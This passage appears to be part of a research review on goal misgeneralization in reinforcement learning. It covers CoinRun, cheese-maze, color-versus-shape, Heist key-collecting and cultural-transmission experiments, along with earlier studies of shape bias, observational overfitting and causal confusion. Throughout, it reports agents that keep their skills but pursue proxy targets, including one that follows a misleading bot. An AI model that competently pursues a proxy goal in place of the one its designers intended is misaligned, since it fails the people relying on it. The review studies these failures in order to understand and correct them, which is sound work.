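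The policy and the value function can disagree because the agent does not use the value function to choose actions. Ordinary levels would not reveal the disagreement, since moving right leads to the wall and the wall is next to the coin. No training level showed anything beyond the wall, however, so both the policy and the value function were receiving unfamiliar inputs once the character had passed through. Still, the result means that correcting the value function would not necessarily correct the behavior.

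A study by Hilton and colleagues had seemed to suggest the opposite a year before the experiment that moved the coin. Their main agent trained for about 2 billion time steps and failed only about 1 level in 200. To find out which objects raised or lowered the value the agent predicted, they used attribution, a method that divides the prediction among the activations in one layer of the network. They then grouped the activations into a few features. One feature responded to coins and usually raised the predicted value. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, triggered this feature by mistake, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

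Hilton and colleagues checked some of their features by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. They checked the feature for enemies moving left in the same way, but not the one for coins.

Hilton and colleagues also noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which can make attributions hard to interpret. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 percent for the coin and 1 percent for the wall, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall, and the prediction would be much the same. The coincidence behind the most familiar example of goal misgeneralization was therefore already in print in 2020. Hilton and colleagues raised it as a problem for interpreting the network, and did not ask which object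 the agent would go to if the coin and the wall were separated.

jbkjr and Langosco ran the published agent on levels with a moved coin, and it ignored the coin just as theirs did. When they repeated the attribution analysis on those levels, the coin generally no longer raised the predicted value, and no single feature picked out coins.

Jacob Hilton replied in the comments that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He was more cautious about the attribution results. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks two squares in the corner of the screen that show the character's speed. This could matter because the coin feature also responded to one of those squares when the character was running right at full speed. Hilton was also concerned that jbkjr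 and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effect. They might not have selected a coin feature with a weaker effect. The test with 950 images avoids this second problem because it compares predicted values directly, without selecting features.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reproduced the failure and tried to use the agent's uncertainty to correct it. They trained a second agent on levels with moved coins and let it take over whenever the first agent seemed unsure of its next action. Over 1,000 levels, the second agent rarely took over when the first reached the coin, and mostly did so at the far wall, after the first had passed the coin.

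To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers to decide when the second agent should take over. A controller that received the screen image brought in the second agent 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A controller that received only the first agent's internal features did so 6.1 percent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 percent without, and tended to do so near ledges. They suggest that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

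That may be too strong. A controller can fail to use information that is present but faint, and Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in a middle layer, so it might not persist into later layers. The evidence does fit the idea that training does little to make an agent track the coin when it can earn every reward without looking for it.

### Cheese in the corner

In the standard Procgen game Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese at a random spot. For this game, Koch and colleagues changed the training levels instead of the test levels, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. They always put the cheese in the top right corner of the training mazes, then tested the agent on the standard game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

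Langosco and colleagues also widened the region where the cheese could appear in training. They trained 15 agents, confining the cheese to the top right square for the first agent, to the top right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later found that the two agents trained with the smallest regions never went for cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, while the others sometimes did.

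Mini and colleagues focused on the agent trained with the cheese always within those 5 × 5 squares. They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. Some of the generator's mazes are only 3 or 5 squares across, so the cheese could probably be anywhere in those mazes during training, which may explain a small part of this result.

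Using three distances in the maze, Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the decision point. Straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, although it has no bearing on the best route through a maze. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several goals depending on context. This is a milder failure than in CoinRun, and a researcher who tested only a handful of mazes could easily have concluded either that the agent was seeking the cheese or that it was not.

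They also found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the decision point in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more effectively, so these channels cannot be the whole mechanism.

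This network clearly detected the cheese and sometimes went to the corner anyway. Its training plausibly explains the contrast with CoinRun. The cheese moved within a small region, so the agent had to locate it to finish a level, whereas a CoinRun agent could finish every level without locating the coin. A researcher who sees an agent ignore a target in a test therefore can't tell from that alone whether the network fails to represent the target or represents it but prioritizes something else.

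Others have since used the same design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues re-created the cheese experiment in 2025 to test a different way of choosing training levels, and checked that low returns came mainly from agents pursuing the corner rather than losing their skills. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study in DistShift, a small grid game with lava, where the goal is always in the top right corner during training but in a random place during testing. The policy is a decision tree, a series of explicit yes-or-no conditions, and the paper argues that a person can detect a wrong goal by reading the tree, without having to think of the right test levels first.

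### A yellow gem or a red line

The CoinRun and cheese maze experiments tested whether the agent would pursue a visible object or a position. In another version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues removed position as a cue and tested color against shape. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it followed color over shape. The 2021 version of the paper describes different objects, with a yellow gem in training and a yellow star and a red gem in the test, but the agent followed color there too.

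It is hard to call this a mistake, because the training reward was equally compatible with "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". Koch and colleagues say the outcome would be undesirable if the designers had wanted an agent that collected a particular shape. The experiment mainly shows that when the reward is compatible with more than one target, the network's inductive bias determines which one the agent pursues.

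That bias can also favor shape over color, as it generally did in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, 12 of them on one target and 96 on two targets in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which object in an unseen pair would be chosen more often about 90 percent of the time.

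Image resolution may explain some of the disagreement. Procgen's mazes lie on a grid of 25 × 25 squares, which the agent sees as a picture 64 pixels wide, so each square is less than 3 pixels across. The mazes of Brown and Young were 8 × 8 in a picture 128 pixels wide, or up to 16 pixels per square. In 3 pixels, a gem is hard to tell from a line, but yellow is still easy to tell from red. If this is right, the 89 percent figure reflects what the agent could see at least as much as any general preference for color.

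Brown and Young also found that a target learned in the first stage of training could still attract an agent after the second stage rewarded something else. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. The last set of training levels would therefore only partly explain such an agent's behavior.

### More keys than chests

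The last of the four experiments uses a modified version of Heist, a Procgen maze game. The agent collects keys and uses one up to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Koch and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then reversed the ratio for the test.

Picking up every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

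Unlike the wall in CoinRun, keys are a means to the reward. An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training, so collecting keys is an imperfect proxy. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal rather loosely as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The reader adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. An agent with that goal would eventually do everything its designers wanted, only more slowly, which would reduce its discounted reward. The episodes in which the agent chases the inventory are more serious, but they look as much like a failure of perception as a wrong goal.

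Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found it hard to define a proxy goal when they re-created this game, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Because their test levels had at most three reachable chests, carrying more than three keys indicated that an agent was overvaluing keys. This count followed the same trends as the return, which supports the view that the agents had kept their skills and were using them to collect keys.

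### Shields and trees

Shah and colleagues added two small grid games in which the objects stay the same and the change comes from how long the agent plays or from its own actions.

In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears, along with the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes had little experience without them. In the 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after they were no longer useful and got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved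 almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

The shield-collecting agent had earned points for apples but never for shields, so its training contained evidence of the real goal. Its preference for shields ended up too strong but not absolute.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down and keeps learning indefinitely, with no separate test. New trees grow faster when more are standing. The paper's formula gives about a 29 percent chance per step that another tree will appear when nine are left, about 9 percent when one is left, and one in a million when none are. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the game, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero,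 the trees never came back.

They interpret this as the agent having learned to chop as fast as possible when the intended goal was to chop sustainably. A simpler description is that it had not yet learned how trees grow. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so the example is less convincing than CoinRun, where the agent needed no new knowledge of the game to pick up a coin in its path.

### How the examples came about

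Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues put the cheese in the corner and set the ratio of chests to keys. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples, which therefore give little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They found two of their cases without designing them: the agent that followed a misleading bot, and InstructGPT, which may not be an example of goal misgeneralization.

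Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of CoinRun's levels for reasons unrelated to goal misgeneralization, and agents trained on the unaltered game learned the wrong target. A benchmark can therefore contain a proxy for its goal that nobody planned. But the researchers who moved the coin were looking for a game with a proxy, so CoinRun is not evidence of how many other Procgen games have one, or how often an agent would prefer it to the intended goal.

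Shah and colleagues propose a way to measure how often training gives an agent the wrong goal. They would vary the features that stay fixed during training, one at a time, in the test and count how many of the changes lead the agent to competently pursue a wrong goal. Brown and Young have come closest to that kind of systematic test, trying every agent on 276 pairs of objects. However, they chose the colors and shapes themselves, and in most of their pairs neither object was the one that training had rewarded. Their results therefore show what agents prefer when there is no right answer, but not how often ordinary training gives an agent the wrong goal when there is a right answer.

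## Earlier tests in which two cues came apart

A few researchers outside AI safety also trained agents with two cues that always agreed, then made the agents choose between them. The closest precedent for the experiments on modified games is a 2017 DeepMind study whose design came from a study of young children.

### A black pencil called "dax"

Children learning their first words tend to assume that a new word for an unfamiliar object refers to its shape, not its color, size or texture. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated this *shape bias* in 1988, using nonsense words such as "dax". In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues gave an artificial agent the same test.

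The agent started at one end of a small simulated room with two rotating objects at the other end. It saw the room as an image 84 pixels wide and received a one-word instruction. It chose an object by walking into it, which typically took about 60 movements. In training, it gained 10 points for the right object, lost 10 for the wrong one, and got nothing if it chose neither within 100 steps.

Training could determine the meaning of most of the words. "Chair" went with chairs of any color, and "blue" with blue objects of any shape. But a nonsense word such as "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context, so from its experience "dax" could equally have meant "black", "pencil" or "black pencil".

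Hill and colleagues then gave the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. Neither blue objects nor forks had appeared in that agent's training, so each object had one familiar feature and one new one. The agent did not learn from these test episodes. Hill and colleagues awarded +10 when it chose the object with the matching shape and −10 when it chose the one with the matching color, and averaged the result over 1,000 random episodes:

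score = 10 × (share of shape choices − share of color choices)

An agent that chose the pencil a quarter of the time and the fork otherwise would score −5. A score near 0 could come from an agent with no preference or from one that rarely reached either object. An agent needs both skill and a consistent preference to score far from 0.

Whether the agent preferred color or shape depended on which other words it was learning. With eight color words and no shape words, it developed a strong color bias. With eight of each, it still preferred color. It showed a notable shape bias only when Hill and colleagues trained it on 20 shape words and no color words.

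Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent preferred color in the balanced case because its input already consists of red, green and blue values, but it has to work out shapes from them, so relying on color may be the quicker way to earn reward. They also trained a modified agent that could weight the layers of its visual network separately, and found that color words drew more on the lower layers and shape words more on the higher ones. But the agent with 20 shape words shows that other training can override the initial advantage of color. Other researchers had found a shape bias in image classifiers with similar convolutional networks, which Hill and colleagues attribute to the classifiers' training data, where most categories depend on shape.

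They trained 16 copies of each agent with different settings and reported only the best five, so it is hard to tell from the results how much individual agents varied.

### The same design without words

In the yellow-gem maze, Langosco and colleagues used nearly the same sequence of steps.

| | Hill and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | A black pencil, when the word is "dax" | A yellow line |
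| Other objects in training | One wrong object, which costs 10 points | None |
| Other training tasks | Color words, shape words or both | None |
| Test | A blue pencil and a black fork | A red line and a yellow gem |
| Measure | Average score over 1,000 episodes, repeated during training | Share of 102 trials |
| Result | Color or shape, depending on the other words | The yellow gem in 89 percent of trials |

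In both experiments, the training reward was compatible with two targets, and the test separated them. The older experiment, by Hill and colleagues, also reversed the agent's preference by changing the rest of its training, without changing what the agent saw or earned when the word was "dax".

They described the outcome as a bias in word learning, not a failure. They suggested that such biases help, since an agent that expects new words to name colors has fewer possible meanings to consider. That description makes sense for their experiment, because nothing in training made either the pencil or the fork the correct answer. The same was true for the children in the original study.

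Hill and colleagues therefore recorded an agent competently pursuing one of two possible targets, and described accurately what it was doing. They did not call the target wrong, so they had no reason to compare the result with other generalization failures. If the yellow gem counts as a wrong target because the designers might have wanted a line, then the black fork is an equally good example, provided someone had wanted "dax" to mean a pencil. The 2017 study has no equivalent of the moved coin, where the reward still identifies the right target in the test. (The paper cites work from as late as 2019, so some of its text is more recent than its date, but it is still older than the goal misgeneralization experiments.)

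Hermann, Hill and colleagues ran a more conventional test the same year in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). They trained an agent in the same simulated world on color words, shape words and phrases combining the two, but held back some of the phrases for the test. The agent could follow many of these new phrases. Color and shape had varied separately in training, so each new phrase had one correct meaning. The test therefore measured whether the agent could combine the two cues, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

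### Three cues at once

In December 2021, after Koch and colleagues had released their preprint, another DeepMind team published a similar experiment with three cues. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put an agent in a two-dimensional room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out. In training, the correct object differed from the other three in color, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature.

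The agents chose the object with the unique color 55.4 percent of the time, the one with the unique shape 24.2 percent and the one with the unique texture 15.4 percent. These add up to 95 percent, so the agents could still find an object that was unique in some way. The averages come from only three training runs, and the figures for shape and texture varied considerably between runs.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained agents to predict short written explanations as well as to earn reward. An agent might have to predict that a choice was correct because the object was "uniquely horizontal-striped". Each agent's explanations were about only one of the three features. The levels and the reward stayed the same, but in the test, agents trained with color explanations chose by color 95.5 percent of the time, those trained with shape explanations chose by shape 87.5 percent of the time, and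 those trained with texture explanations chose by texture 86.2 percent of the time.

This remedy is unusual because it selects among targets that the reward does not distinguish, without adding levels that separate them. But whoever writes the explanations has to know which feature matters. In CoinRun, they would have had to know to mention the coin rather than the wall.

In a further experiment, the agent had to find out which feature mattered. Each episode had four rooms, and the same single feature determined reward in all of them. In the first three rooms, the agent could change one object's color, shape or texture and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a point. In the fourth room, each feature singled out a different object, and the right choice earned ten points. Agents trained with explanations succeeded in 96.9 percent of the easier episodes and 90.5 percent of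 the harder ones. Agents trained without explanations succeeded about 24 percent of the time, roughly the rate expected from choosing among four objects at random. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce agents that test which cue to follow, though in this experiment reward alone was not enough.

Lampinen and colleagues found that agents competently pursued one cue over others, and described this as a bias towards the easiest feature. They likened it to image classifiers' use of "shortcut" features, which are easy to learn but do not fully solve the task. They cite the survey of generalization by Kirk and colleagues but none of the work on goal misgeneralization. Their paper came too late to count as prior art, but it shows that researchers could run this kind of test in 2021 and see it as part of an existing problem.

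### A thousand agents in a small maze

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the agents in the yellow-gem maze had preferred color to shape. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

The original experiment had a flaw. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture to the agent's low resolution made the red line disappear about half the time, but the yellow gem only about 20 percent of the time. When an agent went to the gem, it may often have been unable to see the line.

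Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which the maze was always 5 × 5 squares, the objects had pure colors and the agent could see both shapes. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and its training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

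They measured skill and preference separately. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a long average episode indicated lost skill. To measure preference, they counted how often the agent reached each object first. When they replaced one object with an invisible one, an agent still stepped on it about 20 percent of the time on its way to the other, so they treated a share of 80 percent as a full preference.

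Most of the 100 agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so low resolution was not the only reason for the original result. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem.

The explanation seems to be that the agent receives its picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a full value in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward does not favor one over the other. An agent that relies on green cannot easily see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against a black background and offered them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choices accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred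 the yellow gem to the red line.

This leaves much unexplained. A green line and a yellow gem have the same value in the green channel, so an agent relying on that channel should see both. If it chooses the line, shape may be influencing its choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line, then offered them a yellow line and a red gem, both fully visible in the red channel. The agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. "Color" and "shape" are probably too broad to describe what these agents learned.

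Hill and colleagues had proposed a related explanation in 2017, pointing out that their agent had direct access to color values, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not cite them. The later study's larger sample also revealed rare cases that a study of a handful of agents would probably miss. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the seed alone can change an agent's target, results from three or five agents may not indicate how another agent will behave.

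Recent studies of visual bias in robots do not always test which target the robot is pursuing. *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robot arms on 2,127 variations of a grasping task, including 141 object colors and a range of camera positions. Its bias coefficient is the standard deviation of the success rate divided by the average success rate when one visual factor changes and everything else stays the same. For π₀, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, the coefficient was 37.6 percent for color and 84.9 percent for camera position.

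These figures measure how much the robot's success depends on irrelevant visual details, but not whether a robot that failed had fumbled the object or had skillfully reached for something else. Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean uneven success, whereas Hill and colleagues used it to mean a preference between two targets. Brown and Young's 2026 maze study is much closer to the older design.

### An agent that followed its partner

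*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) separated two cues in a game where the reward made one choice wrong, whereas the reward in the tests of color against shape made neither choice wrong. The DeepMind team wanted an agent that could learn by watching others and remember what it had seen, which they call cultural transmission. Shah and colleagues later used this agent in their example with colored spheres.

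The two cues were the correct order of the spheres and the route of the bot that accompanied the agent. In training, the bot's route matched the correct order. The order is a cycle that works in either direction, so the chance of guessing it with n spheres is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five.

The team measured how much the agent learned from the bot with this formula:

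CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the bot's score. The other terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout the episode (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) or not at all (A_solo). The formula gives about 0 for an agent that ignores the bot. It gives about 0.75 for an agent that can only follow, because that agent matches the bot's score when the bot is present throughout, gets half that score when the bot leaves halfway, and scores nothing alone. It gives about 1 for an agent that also remembers the route perfectly.

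In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and eventually to find the order by trial and error, without help. The agent's reward continued to rise, but CT fell back towards 0. When the team let the size of the world increase during training, the agent no longer reached this last stage. They trained their best agent with automatic domain randomization, which widened the range of worlds when CT was high and narrowed it when CT was low. This kept CT between 0.75 and 0.85.

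More varied worlds therefore helped keep the agent dependent on the bot. Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to use trial and error when the bot was misleading, and an agent in the simplest world had learned to use trial and error. The team did not report whether that agent would have ignored a bot that went the wrong way.

To check that the agent was copying, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a method from a 1965 study of budgerigars, in which different subjects see different solutions to the same problem. Their bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way in every cycle it completed over 1,000 trials. They also presented individual episodes with wrong demonstrations. When the bot switched to an incorrect route halfway through, the agent kept following. When the bot went the wrong way from the start and then disappeared, the agent continued along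 the wrong route.

Bhoopchand and colleagues first present these episodes as evidence that the agent gets its information from the bot, which they had set out to achieve. Later, when discussing limitations, they say that "from a safety perspective" the agent shows "objective misgeneralisation". They cite a forthcoming paper by Shah and colleagues, which then had "objective" instead of "goal" in its title. They also call the behavior unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

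They proposed training the agent with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that it would learn whom to copy. Unreliable partners alone might not be enough, because an unreliable bot can still be worth following, while a bot with a different objective may not be. The agent could already learn the route from a bot whose movements were up to 30 percent noise, although it had never encountered noise in training.

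Seven months later, Shah and colleagues made this agent their main example of goal misgeneralization. They kept a partner present throughout the test, and tried a bot that moved at random as well as the misleading one. They describe the example as found "in the wild" and thank Ed Hughes, a corresponding author of the original paper, for alerting them to it. The agent's developers had therefore applied the label themselves.

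The developers had deliberately encouraged the agent to rely on its partner, though they had not designed it to follow a bad one. They adjusted the worlds to keep CT high and trained the agent's network to predict the partner's position. Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as navigating to rewarding places and the misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. The developers also wanted imitation, but as a means of finding the right spheres. The case counts as goal misgeneralization because the reward depended only on which spheres the agent visited.

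Bhoopchand and colleagues recorded competent behavior towards a wrong target, described it as such, and gave it a separate name. But they attributed it to a lack of variety in training and proposed more variety as the remedy, much as a researcher might for ordinary overfitting. Koch and colleagues had already published their experiments in 2021, so the case is evidence of how another team classified the failure once the concept was available, not of an earlier discovery. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, published in *Nature Communications* in November 2023, keeps the label and still presents the remedy as something that could be tried.

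## Earlier agents that relied on the wrong features

In the tests of color against shape, an agent saw two possible targets and walked up to one of them. Most other reports of agents misled by a coincidence are harder to interpret. They show that a policy reacted to an irrelevant feature, such as a clock on the screen, and that its score fell when that feature stopped being a reliable cue. But an agent can use a feature to decide when to act without pursuing it. For example, an agent that has learned to jump when the clock shows 12 seconds will probably jump into a pit in a new level. This failure would count as goal misgeneralization only if the agent also competently pursued some other goal.

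### A clock in the corner of the screen

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, named the kind of mistake that agents made with the backgrounds in Ninja. Their first example was the Sonic benchmark, which rewards progress to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels until the reward reached about 5,000, then tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and score in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these track progress in a training level. The game plays out in much the same way each time, so the timer is a good guide to the character's position, and the background slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

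Song and colleagues also trained agents that could see only the scoreboard, and these still reached a reward of 5,000. These agents couldn't respond to obstacles as they appeared, so they were closer to Brute, the algorithm that replays a good sequence of button presses. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the three-layer network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. Both gains were larger than the standard deviation of 40 between runs. But the agents still earned only about a quarter of their training reward on new levels, so reliance on the scoreboard explains a small part of the gap between training and new levels.

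These figures give the reward in the new levels but not what the agents did there. The reward is for distance to the right, so a low figure means the character did not get far. It probably died or got stuck, but the figures alone can't confirm that.

To study the problem in isolation, Song and colleagues modeled what an agent sees as a combination of two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the objects, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, g_θ produces features that depend on the level, and h combines them. Only g changes between levels. The rules and rewards stay the same, so a policy that does worse in a new level must have been relying on features from g.

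A standard problem from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, shows why training doesn't prevent this. The best action is always a fixed linear function of the state, Ps. The agent receives two encoded copies of the state, one in a code that never changes and one in a code specific to the level. If it trains on a single level, it can decode either copy or mix the two:

action = α × (Ps from the fixed code) + (1 − α) × (Ps from the level's code)

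In that level the result is Ps for any value of α, so every mixture earns the same reward. In a new level, the agent decodes the second copy with the wrong code and gets noise. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from a random starting point cannot remove the unwanted term, so a generalization gap is unavoidable. In their experiments, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the length of the level-specific copy.

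An agent of this kind outputs a weaker version of the correct command with added noise. This is a loss of skill, because the agent has no other goal to pursue in place of the intended one.

The model also does not cover the best-known case of goal misgeneralization. Observational overfitting comes from coincidences that differ between levels, but the CoinRun agents went wrong because of one that never varied, since the coin is next to the end wall in every level of the original game. Whatever stays the same across all levels belongs to f, so the wall is a useful feature by this definition, and an agent that steers by it has not overfitted.

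Song and colleagues tested agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place. They trained 16 networks, most of them designed for classifying images, on 100 levels. The networks scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. The researchers published only scores, but we can infer some of how the agents failed from the layout of the game. An agent that reached the far wall would have got the coin, so those that missed it must have died, got stuck or run out of time, which means they had lost their skill, whatever features they were relying on.

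Bigger networks did not memorize more in a test where agents saw only the level-specific part of the observation and could succeed only by memorizing each level's code. The three-layer network succeeded with 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA with 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA failed even with 2. Larger fully connected networks generalized better on CoinRun with unlimited training levels. Song and colleagues attribute this to *implicit regularization*, a tendency of training to settle on simpler solutions in some architectures.

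*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* describes the failure as an agent that may "mistakenly correlate reward with certain spurious features". This is accurate, but it only describes what the policy depends on. The paper distinguishes observational overfitting from other kinds of overfitting by which part of the environment changes, not by whether the agent remains competent.

### The brake light

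A similar mistake occurs in imitation learning, where a policy learns without reward by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the mistake with two networks that learn to drive from recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked.

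In most frames where the driver is braking, the driver was already braking a moment earlier, so the brake light is on. The network that sees the light can therefore predict braking very well from the light alone, and it will do equally well on held-out recordings, where the light and the brake still go together. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes. Because the network brakes only when the light is on, it never starts braking, even when a pedestrian steps out. It therefore drives worse than the network that cannot see the light.

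The example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by showing the policy the expert's previous action. They drew it on the screen as a small number in Pong and two other Atari games, and added it to the list of measurements in two simpler control tasks. Policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as policies that didn't, or never earned it. In Pong, these policies played worse even though they predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better.

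They also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's own recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

More collisions and interventions suggest that the car became less skilled. A car that repeats its last action isn't trying to reach a destination. Even if it were, it would be an awkward example of goal misgeneralization, because no reward had identified the intended goal. Shah and colleagues counted an image classifier among their examples, so they might still have accepted the car, but only if it had been doing the wrong thing competently.

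A policy could depend on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, so De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset. They then looked for the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagreed, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. Both methods add information that the recordings lack. Similarly, in later work, CoinRun agents needed some levels with the coin elsewhere before training could favor the coin over the wall.

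*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still gives the brake light as a classic example. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that found the same confusion in reward functions learned from human preferences. These reward functions picked up the wrong causes in three robot tasks, even when learned from many preferences. If an agent then pursued the wrong thing, it would be following its reward, so the fault would be reward misspecification.

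### Small changes to familiar games

Some researchers trained an agent in one fixed environment and then changed a detail. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points the first time it walks along each segment of a grid, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches it.

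Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game so that they could edit its internal state and start an agent in situations that no sequence of moves could have produced, such as an opening board with one segment already filled in. That board is closer to completion than the usual one, yet in their example the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward. They also changed the player's starting position, added a segment, shifted an enemy along its path and removed enemies. Filling in segments and moving the player lowered performance the most.

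They checked whether the altered games were simply harder by training new agents on each. Those agents earned 77 percent of the baseline reward with segments filled in and 90 percent with a random starting position, so a good score was possible in both. (With enemies removed, the new agents managed only 14 percent, which makes that comparison much less useful.)

Witty and colleagues also watched the agent play. It was "predominantly remaining stationary" and often finished an episode without covering a single segment, which is a clear loss of skill. It was not avoiding the enemies well either, since these episodes ended early. The network also consistently overestimated how much reward the agent would receive. Starting each training episode with 50 random moves nearly doubled the agent's reward in the altered games.

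The behavior is much less clear in Gamrian and Goldberg's *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018). They trained an agent on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, and it scored 302. They then altered the picture by adding shapes that had no effect on the game, and trained a second network to translate each altered picture back into an ordinary one before the agent saw it.

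| Addition to the picture | Score | Score with translated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Square that changes place | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

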